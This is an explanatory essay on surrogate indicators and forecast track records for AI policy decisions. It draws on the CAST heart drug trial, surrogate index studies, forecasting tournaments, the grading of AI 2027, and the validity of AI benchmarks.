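Some people who survive a heart attack have frequent extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Doctors knew that these patients were more likely to die suddenly, and they had drugs that suppressed the extra beats. They did not know whether the drugs also prevented deaths, as the *Preliminary report* (1989) of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) acknowledged.

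The CAST researchers looked for patients whose extra heartbeats a drug could suppress, then randomly assigned them to take that drug or a placebo. The researchers soon stopped using two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because they looked too dangerous. In the final results, after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on either drug had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (Journal Watch, 1991).

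| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the encainide comparison | 432 | 425 |
| Patients in the flecainide comparison | 323 | 318 |
| Deaths from irregular heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3% on the drugs and 3.5% on placebo. The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how the researchers changed the enrolment rules to recruit patients at greater risk of serious rhythm problems, who might have had more to gain. They stopped that trial early too, because deaths and cardiac arrests were more common on the drug. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, a later case report and review, the drugs suppressed the extra beats, but patients taking them were more likely to die of dangerous rhythm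 disturbances, even though they had these disturbances about as often as patients not taking the drugs.

Extra beats were still a good predictor of death, and a hospital would have been right to count them when deciding which patients to monitor. But a doctor who used the same count to compare the drugs with the placebo would have preferred the drugs.

### Prentice's criterion

A *surrogate* is an indicator used in place of the long-run outcome to estimate an action's effect on that outcome. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out the criterion a surrogate must meet before researchers can use it to judge a treatment. It is the surrogacy condition mentioned earlier, which holds when the action adds no information about the outcome once we know the surrogate.

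W ⊥ Y | S

Here W is the treatment or action, S is the surrogate and Y is the long-run outcome. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the vertical bar means "once we know". In CAST, the criterion would require patients with the same number of extra beats to face the same risk of death whether or not they took a drug. The results rule that out, because patients on the drugs had fewer extra beats but died more often.

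A surrogate can fail because the action also affects the outcome by a path that the surrogate does not measure, as the heart drugs did. It can also fail because something else influences both the surrogate and the outcome, so they move together without one causing the other. In the World Bank's *Using a Surrogate Index to estimate long-term treatment impacts*, the economist David McKenzie gives an example based on his work on wage subsidies for young women in Jordan. Suppose some women always work, some never work, and some work only while an employer receives a subsidy for them. Past records would show that women with jobs at 23 usually had jobs at 30, so early employment would look like an excellent surrogate. But the subsidy would raise employment at 23 only among women who stop working when it ends, so the surrogate would wrongly predict higher employment at 30, even though the subsidy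 does no harm.

McKenzie's example shows how demanding the criterion is, since the long-run outcome must not depend on how somebody came to have a given value of the surrogate. In AI policy, a country with few incidents because its developers are cautious would need to have the same prospects as one with few incidents because a law prevented them.

Researchers can test the criterion directly if they observe the treatment, the surrogate and the outcome for the same people. By then they know what that treatment did, so the test is useful mainly for judging similar treatments later.

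### Building a surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, propose combining several short-run results into one prediction of the long-run outcome. A job-training programme might affect later earnings through employment, wages and reliance on welfare, for instance, and no single one of these would capture its whole effect. The method has three steps:

1. Find older data that record both short-run and long-run results for the same people, and fit a formula that predicts the long-run result from the short-run ones.
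2. Apply the formula to the people in a new study, whose long-run results are still years away. Each person's predicted result is their surrogate index.
3. Compare the average index of people who received the treatment with that of people who did not. The difference is the estimated long-run effect.

*Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) illustrates the steps with a cash transfer to parents of eight-year-olds. Researchers want to know whether the transfer will lead more children to finish high school at 18, and they can observe school enrolment and test scores at age ten. Suppose that in older data, enrolled children are 40 percentage points more likely to graduate than other children with the same scores, and each standard deviation in test scores adds 10 points. If the transfer raises enrolment by 5 percentage points and scores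 by a tenth of a standard deviation, the index implies that it will raise graduation by 0.05 × 40 + 0.1 × 10 = 3 percentage points.

In symbols, let X stand for what researchers know about a person before the treatment, such as sex or parents' education. For somebody with short-run results s and background x, the index is the average outcome among similar people in the older data:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

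If researchers assign the treatment at random, the estimated effect is the average of μ(S, X) among treated people minus its average among untreated people. For this to equal the real long-run effect, three assumptions have to hold:

- Unconfounded treatment: W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) | X in the new study. Y(1) and Y(0) are the long-run outcomes a person would have with and without the treatment, and S(1) and S(0) are the corresponding short-run results. Among people with the same background, who receives the treatment must be unrelated to how they would fare either way. Random assignment ensures this.
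- Surrogacy: W ⊥ Y | S, X in the new study. This is Prentice's criterion for people with the same background, with S now covering all the short-run results together.
- Comparability: G ⊥ Y | S, X, where G records whether a person belongs to the older data or the new study. People with the same background and the same short-run results must have the same long-run prospects in both.

The method also needs overlap between the groups. Treated and untreated people must both occur at each value of the surrogates, and the older data must include people like those in the new study. Otherwise the estimate extrapolates to cases the data don't cover.

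Adding surrogates makes the surrogacy assumption more plausible but cannot guarantee that it holds. In an example from Athey and colleagues, people who click on informative online advertisements tend to buy, so clicks look like a good surrogate for purchases. But a misleading advertisement attracts clicks from people who have no interest in the product. Measuring the time they then spend on the seller's website would reveal part of the mistake. *Semiparametric Estimation of Long-Term Treatment Effects* (Chen and Ritzwoller, 2022) mentions applications of the method to free college tuition, farming technology in Paraguay and changes to Twitter.

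### Six quarters in place of nine years

Athey and colleagues tested their method on a programme whose long-run effect researchers had already measured. The programme, California's Greater Avenues for Independence, offered job assistance to welfare recipients in the 1980s. In Riverside, a randomised trial assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, and researchers followed them for nine years. The programme raised the share of people employed in an average quarter by 6.4 percentage points. The effect was large at first and then declined.

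The team hid Riverside's long-run results and fitted the prediction formula to data from 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, without using who had received the programme there. They then estimated the nine-year effect in Riverside from its early records of employment, earnings and welfare payments.

| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far | Surrogate index estimate |
|---|---|---|
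| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

*Estimated effect on employment in percentage points, from Athey and colleagues. The measured nine-year effect was 6.4.*

With six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the measured effect. Assuming that the early effect would last would have produced an estimate almost twice as large as the measured effect. The index was also close for earnings, with an estimate of $239 a quarter against a measured $249.

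This is a success, although the conditions were favourable. The long-run outcome was an average over all 36 quarters, including the six that the researchers used as surrogates. Four or five quarters would have given a lower estimate, and a team without the nine-year results would not have known that six were enough. Athey and colleagues therefore want researchers to build a library of surrogates that have matched long-run results in several similar studies.

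Checks of the assumptions gave mixed results. Given six quarters of a person's records, knowing whether that person had been in the programme no longer helped to predict long-run employment, which supports surrogacy. But comparability failed, because later employment was about 1.1 percentage points lower in Riverside than among people with similar early records elsewhere, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The estimate may still have been accurate because a difference that lowers everyone's prospects equally cancels out when researchers subtract the control group's outcomes from the treated group's.

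Athey and colleagues also used the six quarters of data to calculate the range of possible effects without each assumption. The effect could lie anywhere from −18.6 to +12.4 percentage points without assuming surrogacy, and from −7.6 to +19.4 without assuming comparability. In both cases, they could not tell from the early data alone whether the programme helped or harmed.

### Nine long-run trials

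Bernard and colleagues tried the method on nine randomised trials in development economics, with follow-ups of 5 to 20 years. The programmes included cash transfers in Colombia and Mexico, cash grants in Sri Lanka and Uganda, deworming in Kenya, psychotherapy in Pakistan and a scheme to empower girls and women in Bangladesh. For each trial, the team measured the long-run effect in the ordinary way, then hid the long-run results and tried to estimate the same effect from earlier surveys.

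The researchers fitted the prediction formula to the control group of the same trial. This made the data as comparable as possible, so the test was easier in that respect than one using records from another place or decade. They tried five ways of fitting the formula, from using a single surrogate to applying machine-learning methods, each with and without pre-treatment information. The main comparison covered 743 combinations of outcome, surrogates and treatment.

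All ten versions underestimated the effects on average, by between 0.05 and 0.07 standard deviations of the outcome. The average measured effect was 0.105 standard deviations, so the typical estimate was about half the measured effect or a little less. Larger effects were underestimated by more. Bernard and colleagues think the main reason is that the early surveys missed some of the ways the programmes worked. A survey at age ten might record a child's height and test scores but miss the social skills that later help the child find a job.

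The surrogate estimates were more precise than the direct ones, with standard errors 52% as large on average, because the index ignores variation in the long-run outcome that the surrogates cannot predict. This precision makes the method attractive when data are noisy, but a narrow margin of error around an estimate that is half the true size could give a policymaker false confidence.

The size of the bias did not depend on how well the formula predicted outcomes in the control group, which weakens the case for choosing surrogates by their predictive record. The evidence was inconclusive on whether longer gaps between surrogate and outcome made the bias worse.

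Bernard and colleagues suggest treating a surrogate estimate as a reasonable lower bound on a long-run benefit. Relying on that for a single decision would be risky, because the estimates were too low only on average, and some were too high.

*Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) describes one way an early indicator can make a new treatment look more effective than it will be alone. If people in the older data received further help after their early improvement, an estimate based on those data attributes the benefits of that later help to the early improvement.

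### Evidence from online companies

Online companies have much more data because they constantly run randomised comparisons of different versions of a product. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined 200 such tests at Netflix, covering 1,098 variations of its personalisation algorithms. They asked whether an index based on the first 14 days would lead to the same conclusions as measuring the effect over 63 days.

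The conclusions agreed about 95% of the time, but always answering "no clear effect" would have matched the full data about 79% of the time, because that share of the variations had no statistically significant effect over 63 days. Of the variations Netflix would have launched based on the index, 79% also qualified for launch based on the full data. Of all the variations that qualified based on the full data, Netflix would have launched 65% using the index. It would not have launched any variation with a significantly negative 63-day result.

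Zhang and colleagues argue that Netflix would still gain from the faster method. It would need about 53% more tests to make up for the improvements it missed, but two-week tests would let it run up to four times as many. A government that makes one licensing decision can't make up for a mistake by running more tests.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought short-run and long-run effects rarely point in opposite directions, but they knew of exceptions, especially when a company changes how it treats low-quality content. Facebook once removed some of its quality safeguards from the ranking of posts for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less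 active.

The participants also agreed that a surrogate works well only for the kind of experiment it was validated on. One that has worked for changes to notifications could be very misleading about changes to ranking. A company also cannot validate a surrogate without running at least some long experiments. Even then, companies quickly stop experiments that are going badly, so they learn less about how well the surrogate detects harm, which is what an AI regulator would care about most.

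### The surrogate paradox

Statisticians call it the *surrogate paradox* when an action improves a surrogate but worsens the outcome that the surrogate normally predicts. CAST is a real example, and a simple calculation shows how the same thing could happen with AI policy.

Suppose that, in past data, each additional serious incident goes with a 0.02 percentage point higher risk of catastrophe. A new policy prevents 40 incidents, so officials credit it with reducing the risk by 40 × 0.02 = 0.8 points. But the policy is expensive to comply with, and only two companies can afford to keep building the most capable systems. A single failure at either company could now do much more damage, which adds 1.0 point to the risk without adding to the incident count. The full effect is:

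Change in risk = −0.8 + 1.0 = +0.2 percentage points

If the risk was 6% without the policy, the officials would believe they had reduced it to 5.2% when they had raised it to 6.2%. This could happen even if they were right that the policy prevents 40 incidents and that preventing each one reduces the risk by 0.02 points. Checking the count more carefully would not reveal the problem, because the harm comes from something the count does not measure.

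The officials can use this reasoning without knowing the exact size of the hidden effect. The policy does more harm than good if it adds more than 0.8 points through other paths, so they can ask whether an effect that large is plausible. Athey and colleagues give a more general version. If researchers can defend a limit on how much a treatment affects the outcome apart from its effect on the surrogates, and the older data are comparable, the surrogate estimate is off by at most that limit. With a limit of 1.0 point in either direction, the policy's effect would lie between −1.8 and +0.2 points.

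### The assumptions applied to licensing

The government considering licences for large training runs would struggle to satisfy any of the three assumptions. It makes one decision for one country, so nothing resembles random assignment. Comparing countries with and without licences would help a little, but governments may adopt them because they already face greater danger, and an AI system built in one country can cause harm in another.

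Surrogacy is doubtful for each of the officials' indicators. Licensing could change the risk of catastrophe in ways that don't show up in benchmark scores or incident counts, for example by concentrating the industry or by giving officials experience that helps them in a later emergency. The scheme would also remain in force after the 2030 review. Sigerson and colleagues point out that a permanent change violates the usual surrogacy assumption, because it keeps affecting the outcome after researchers have measured the surrogate.

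Using the passage of a binding AI safety law as the indicator has a more basic flaw. If the licensing scheme is itself such a law, adopting it guarantees that the indicator comes true, so the indicator can't help officials judge whether adopting the scheme was a good decision.

Comparability is the one assumption that nobody can begin to test. Fitting the prediction formula would require data on many centuries with advanced AI, including the number of incidents early in each one and whether a catastrophe followed, and no such century has finished. A figure like the example's 0.02 points per incident therefore can't be estimated from real data, and anyone who used one would have to rely on judgement.

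Officials could borrow a figure from another technology, perhaps by studying how minor accidents in aviation or nuclear power relate to major ones. But they would be assuming that AI follows the same pattern, with no long-run AI outcomes to check it against. A similar problem arises in medicine. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors extended the CAST results from heart attack survivors to patients with quite different heart conditions, without direct evidence for those patients. If even a clear result from a randomised trial cannot safely be applied to other groups of heart patients, a pattern from aviation is weak support for a forecast about AI.

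### Asking forecasters instead

Without data, officials can ask forecasters whether the decision would still change their forecasts once they knew the indicator's value. Each forecaster estimates the risk of catastrophe with and without licences, first assuming few serious incidents by 2030 and then assuming many. If the surrogacy condition holds, licences should make no difference to the estimate in either case.

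Suppose the AI adviser, which put the risk at 6% without licences and 5% with them, gives these answers:

| Incidents by 2030 | Risk without licences | Risk with licences |
|---|---|---|
| Few | 3.6% | 4.6% |
| Many | 7.6% | 8.6% |

The adviser also thinks that licences would raise the chance of few incidents from 40% to 90%. These figures reproduce its overall estimates, since 0.4 × 3.6 + 0.6 × 7.6 = 6.0 without licences and 0.9 × 4.6 + 0.1 × 8.6 = 5.0 with them. They also show that the adviser does not regard the incident count as a valid surrogate, because for any given count it expects risk to be 1 point higher with licences than without them.

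Without licences, the risk differs by 4 points between few and many incidents. Officials who judged the scheme only by the incident count would multiply those 4 points by the 50-point rise in the chance of few incidents and conclude that licensing cuts the risk by 2 points, twice the reduction the adviser expects. Calculating the value of information cannot reveal this error, because the count could be an informative indicator throughout.

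The extra point could be justified even if licences do no other harm. A low count without licences might suggest that AI is safer than people feared, whereas a low count with licences might only show that the licences prevented minor accidents. The adviser would then be right to find the first case more reassuring. Officials should therefore ask for reasons as well as numbers. As with other conditional forecasts about policy, forecasters should imagine the decision with all else equal.

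If forecasters answer that licences would still matter, officials have a reason to stop using the count as the sole measure of success and to look for another indicator that captures the effect the count misses. For example, if forecasters worry that large training runs will move abroad, officials could track where developers carry them out.

An answer that licences would make no further difference is much weaker evidence. It may mean that the count captures everything important, or only that nobody has thought of what it misses. Before CAST, a panel of doctors convinced that extra beats caused the deaths might well have approved the beat count as a surrogate. But *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that earlier safety data had already linked flecainide to new rhythm problems, particularly in people with heart disease. Asking the panel how else the drug might affect survival could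 have brought up that evidence.

Researchers could use finished trials to test how well people predict which surrogates will miss part of an effect. They could describe the programmes and early surveys from the nine development trials to forecasters who do not know the results, then compare the forecasters' predictions with the effects measured after 5 to 20 years.

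## Whether near-term accuracy carries over to distant outcomes

If the officials give up on finding an indicator that captures all of licensing's effects on the risk of catastrophe, they could still use the 2030 review to test the adviser's judgement. They would score its forecasts and, if the scores are good, trust its views on 2100 more. This avoids the comparability assumption, which requires an indicator to keep the same link with the outcome in new conditions. The forecast questions could even be about something unrelated to catastrophe, such as the price of hydrogen. But the test is only useful if the adviser's skill at forecasting the next few years carries over to later decades.

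The 2020 research agenda *Forecasting AI Progress* treated as an open question whether people who are well calibrated up to five years ahead are also well calibrated beyond that. Since then, questions from a 2022 tournament and from a much older study have reached their resolution dates.

### The 2022 tournament

In a forecasting tournament held from June to October 2022, superforecasters and specialists barely changed each other's views on existential risk. The tournament's 169 participants made forecasts on 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about dates as late as 2100. By mid-2025, 38 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those forecasts with the results.

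Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more.

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

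*Probability each group gave to what happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute.*

If these results were independent, together they would favour the specialists' forecasts by a factor of about 65. But all four depended heavily on how fast language models improved, so they may amount to one surprise counted four times. In that case, the combined factor is closer to the two to four that each result provides alone. Even the specialists gave the olympiad result only about a 1 in 12 chance.

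Both groups expected climate technology to progress faster than it did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected slower change than the specialists in both fields, which made their forecasts less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate.

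Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and specialists answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that always predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was no evidence that even the median beat trend extrapolation. Officials who plan to reward an adviser for a good score in 2030 should first calculate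 the score they would have got by extending the trend.

The institute then checked whether the more accurate participants held different views about the risks by 2100. The correlations between short-run accuracy and the long-run risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

### What a correlation near zero can show

With 169 people, a measured correlation of zero has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.15. If only half of them answered the relevant question, the margin is about ±0.21. The tournament's results therefore make a strong relationship unlikely but do not rule out a modest one.

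The uncertainty about real skill is greater, because a score on 38 questions is partly luck. Random error in the scores weakens the correlation that researchers see:

Measured correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences in skill. If it were 0.4, a true correlation of 0.24 would appear as 0.24 × √0.4, or about 0.15. Reliability may well have been low in the tournament because the participants were all fairly skilled, so luck would account for more of the differences between them.

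The main limitation is that the institute compared near-term accuracy with opinions about 2100, because nobody knows yet whose opinions are accurate. A larger sample would not remove this limitation. Suppose the most accurate quarter of participants all put a risk at 5%, while half of the least accurate quarter say 1% and half say 9%. Both quarters average 5%, so accuracy does not correlate with the estimates, even though the better forecasters agree on an answer that may be correct. Comparing the spread of opinions within each quarter would reveal such a pattern.

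A clear correlation would have been hard to interpret too. If the best short-run forecasters had given lower estimates of long-run risk, the reason could have been that they understood the future better or that they tend to expect little change.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) preferred the superforecasters' lower risk estimates to those of the specialists, partly because the scant evidence on track records was consistent with that choice. The two groups' near-equal accuracy on the resolved questions weakens this argument, since it gives no reason to prefer either group.

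The same paper also relied on the finding that people with lower estimates of catastrophic risk were better at predicting what others would forecast. That skill may provide little evidence about the subject itself. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts on computer systems that could have experiences of their own, found that how well experts predicted their peers' answers was largely unrelated to their own beliefs. Those who predicted better tended to expect faster growth in the number of digital minds, but no correlation remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

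The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, which the superforecasters thought 1% likely and the specialists 9%. The institute can then compare accuracy over three years with accuracy over roughly eight. That would directly test whether skill carries over to a longer horizon, although 2100 would still be seventy years away.

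### Forecasts over 25 years

A few much longer forecasts can already be checked. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examines a small part of Tetlock's project on political judgement. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 had estimated how likely various countries were to test a nuclear weapon and declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast secessions and changes to national borders. To give the forecasters a fair chance, the researchers chose topics on which change was uncommon but not negligible. They compared people who had worked professionally on each topic with highly educated people who had not.

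| Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: always predicting no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: always predicting no change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

*Lower scores are better. Figures from Tetlock and colleagues.*

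Errors increased on both topics as forecasts looked further ahead, about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Even at 25 years, both specialists and generalists did better than someone who always predicted no change. The nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that declared themselves nuclear powers within 25 years and 9% to those that did not, while the generalists gave 52% and 13%. On borders, the specialists had no advantage over any time span.

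Some people can therefore forecast some political events 25 years ahead, which sceptics had called impossible. Tetlock and colleagues also suggest that forecasters who do well early lose accuracy more slowly. Their study is a weak test of that idea because its forecasts were cumulative. Pakistan's nuclear tests in 1998 settled the 5-year, 10-year and 25-year questions asked in 1997 at once, so anyone who was right about the first was automatically right about the others. A forecast about AI in 2030 does not overlap with a forecast about 2100 in this way. All the positive results on nuclear weapons came from India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues concede that they asked easy questions about a calm period.

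The difference between the topics may be more useful to officials than the overall scores. Nuclear specialists seem to have asked whether a country had a weapons programme, whether it felt threatened, and whether other states could reassure or pressure it into stopping, all of which still mattered decades later. One specialist wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. Tetlock and colleagues think it plausible that people who study secession had fewer lasting principles to use. An adviser's early success on AI likewise deserves more weight if it comes from understanding something that will still influence events in the 2050s.

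The researchers also projected how errors would grow over 50 and 100 years. They fitted this curve, in which t is the number of years ahead and α and β determine how soon and how steeply errors rise:

Brier score = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/α)^−β)

On this projection, the nuclear specialists would still beat someone who always answers 50% when forecasting a century ahead, while the border forecasters would fall to that level soon after 50 years. But always answering 50% is a poor method for uncommon events. Its error score is 0.25, about twice that of always predicting no change on the 25-year nuclear questions.

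Accuracy about technology may fall more abruptly. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites an analysis in which about 38–39% of technology forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did. It also describes an exercise in which 13 of 18 predictions were correct. In his review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser found that such success rates depend heavily on which predictions people choose to make and how strictly others judge those predictions.

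### Grading AI 2027

Readers can also judge a scenario's distant claims by its nearer ones. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI companies automating first their programming and then their research, with AI greatly surpassing people by the end of 2027. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) compared the scenario with events three and a half months after publication, about 13% of the way to its most dramatic developments.

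The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in February 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, with most of the qualitative predictions on schedule. The 65% figure depended on the averaging method. Averaging by category gave 58–66%, whereas the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The project averaged by category so that computing power, the subject of seven of the 15 predictions, would not dominate the result.

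The scenario's prediction of how much AI would speed up programmers got a low grade partly because its starting point was too high. The AI Futures Project later decided that it had overestimated the speed-up at the start of 2025. It told readers that its new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year. Revenue, however, was ahead of the scenario, according to a reply by one of the scenario's authors on Second Thoughts.

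Later in 2026 the authors raised their overall estimate to roughly 70–90% of the predicted pace. The two estimates are not strictly comparable, because they had dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and computing power. They calculated that at 75% of the predicted pace, AI would be able to take over programming at a leading company in mid-2027.

A result near 100% would still say little about how the story ends. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that AI will begin to accelerate its own development as sharply as the scenario describes. They expect the observed early pace with 80% probability if that acceleration is coming and 60% if it is not. Their estimate should then rise to:

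(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 25%

The increase is small because many different futures start with the same two years. Computing power and benchmark scores would grow fast whether AI research soon became automated or hit an obstacle in 2028. The authors wrote in February that even the 2026 indicators would probably not make them highly confident about whether the acceleration would begin in 2027. The scenario also has two endings, one in which AI kills almost everyone and one in which people keep control of it. Both endings follow the same account of 2025 and 2026, so grading the predictions for those years can't show which ending is more likely.

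Getting most of the measurable parts of a forecast right can also hide one decisive error. A reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quoted a retrospective on researcher Ajeya Cotra's earlier model of when AI would reach certain capabilities. She had predicted company spending and the price of computing roughly correctly. But she had assumed algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%, which threw off the whole estimate.

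### The habit of expecting little change

Some people doubt that short-run accuracy is the right kind of skill. Most things usually change little, so forecasters earn good scores by predicting small changes, whether or not they understand what could cause a large one. The tournament's results fit this account fairly well, since individuals could not beat the rule of predicting no change. If advanced AI breaks with the past, a government that chose its advisers for their accuracy over a few quiet years may have chosen the people least prepared for it.

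Tetlock and colleagues use nuclear war to illustrate the danger of relying on near-term accuracy. In 1997, nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 5% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while generalists gave 13%. No one did, and over the 10-year and 25-year questions the specialists had the better (lower) Brier score, 0.01 against 0.06. If a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, the same forecasts would have scored 0.85 for the specialists and 0.73 for the generalists. The researchers warn that we should expect "bolt-from-the-blue events to topple top forecasters" whenever experts are more dismissive of a risk than other people. The groups also gave nearly the same probability for the next hundred years, 40% and 42%, so knowing which group had forecast better did not narrow the uncertainty over that period.

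Good forecasters may be especially exposed because of how they extend a risk over time. If the annual risk p stays constant, the chance of at least one event in T years is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^T

If the risk stays constant, a 10% risk over five years implies a risk of 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, over 25 years. The nuclear specialists kept closer to this rule than others did, which helped them in a period when it held. It would mislead them if AI made the 2040s much more dangerous than the 2020s. Tetlock and colleagues raise the possibility that people have to trade short-term accuracy against long-term accuracy.

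Karger and colleagues report that in the 2022 tournament, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when there is less risk that events will embarrass them. The worried participants could answer that they expect little danger until AI becomes far more capable. Either explanation would produce ordinary forecasts for the next few years, so scoring those forecasts cannot show which one is right.

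This is a good reason not to treat a short record as proof of long-run judgement, but it does not help anyone whose record is bad. A person who wrongly expected cheap hydrogen by 2024 has not shown that they can foresee sudden change. An ordinary near term does not support a theory that predicted it, because rival theories predicted it too. Tetlock and colleagues add that giving the best forecasters no weight would require certainty that a break with the past had made their records worthless.

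Near-term questions can also penalise excessive caution. The superforecasters gave a low probability to an AI winning an olympiad gold medal, which lowered their accuracy within three years. Officials could therefore include several questions on fast-moving areas of AI in the 2030 review, alongside questions on which experts have often expected too much. If an adviser does worse than a trend line on both kinds of question, the government would need some other reason to trust their forecasts for 2100. Among advisers who do better, small differences in score should count for very little when judging forecasts that far ahead.

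Two forecasters with the same score may have reasoned very differently. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who both give North Korea an 18% chance of becoming a nuclear power within ten years. One thinks the regime has only a 20% chance of surviving but a 90% chance of building a bomb if it does, while the other thinks it has a 90% chance of surviving but only a 20% chance of building a bomb if it does. They would receive identical scores in 2007, but once it became clear that the regime would survive, the first should have put the chance of a bomb at 90% and the second at 20%.

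## Capability benchmarks as indicators

Several of the forecasts that went wrong in the 2022 tournament were about benchmark scores. The best such score is one of the indicators the officials are considering for their 2030 review, and it is easy to check because developers usually publish results when they release a model. To use it as a stand-in for long-run outcomes, the officials need separate evidence for each of three assumptions: that the score reflects an ability, that AI systems with this ability can do useful or dangerous work, and that the work will affect the economy or the risk of catastrophe.

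| Step | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| From score to ability | Systems that do well on the test also do well on other tests of the same ability |
| From ability to real work | The same systems succeed at tasks that people need done, under ordinary working conditions |
| From real work to wider effects | Output, incomes or accidents change once many people use the systems |
| From wider effects to the long-run outcome | Changes of this kind have made such outcomes better or worse, which nobody can yet observe for AI |

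Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that good evidence for each step in a chain of inferences does not automatically support the whole chain. One study might test a model on legal exam questions. Another might test a product built on that model, using a firm's own cases and counting errors only after lawyers have checked the answers. Both studies could be sound without showing that exam scores predict good legal work. Reynolds would check whether adjoining studies cover the same system, cases, conditions, outcome and period, and ask for further evidence wherever they differ.

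The mathematics of correlation shows how much can go missing between two well-supported steps. Suppose benchmark scores have a correlation of 0.7 with success at work, and success at work has a correlation of 0.7 with economic effects. The correlation between scores and economic effects must then lie within this range:

0.7 × 0.7 ± √((1 − 0.7²) × (1 − 0.7²)) = 0.49 ± 0.51

It could therefore be anything from −0.02 to 1. Only a study that measured both ends of the chain could narrow it down.

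### Whether a test measures the ability in its name

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures the property in its name. For example, mathematics contests that forbid calculators use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring what Matters* that results on such problems would not predict how well a language model handles larger numbers. They reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. Most articles defined the ability they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

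Researchers can check construct validity by comparing how different tests rank the same models. Two tests of reasoning should produce similar rankings, and each should agree less with tests of other abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as closely as they agreed with one another. A high reasoning score may therefore show little more than general ability.

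Labels were even less reliable for safety tests. Tests of bias, or of whether models refuse harmful requests, often agreed only weakly with other tests of the same name. They may still be good tests, since a word like "bias" may cover several distinct problems. But some seem to measure something else. BBQ is often the only bias test that developers report for commercial models. In one example of its questions, a man and a woman go to the gym together, and the model has to answer which of them is strong, though the text doesn't say. A model that picks the man may be biased, or it may reason badly. BBQ's accuracy rankings agreed more closely with those of reasoning tests than with those of other bias tests.

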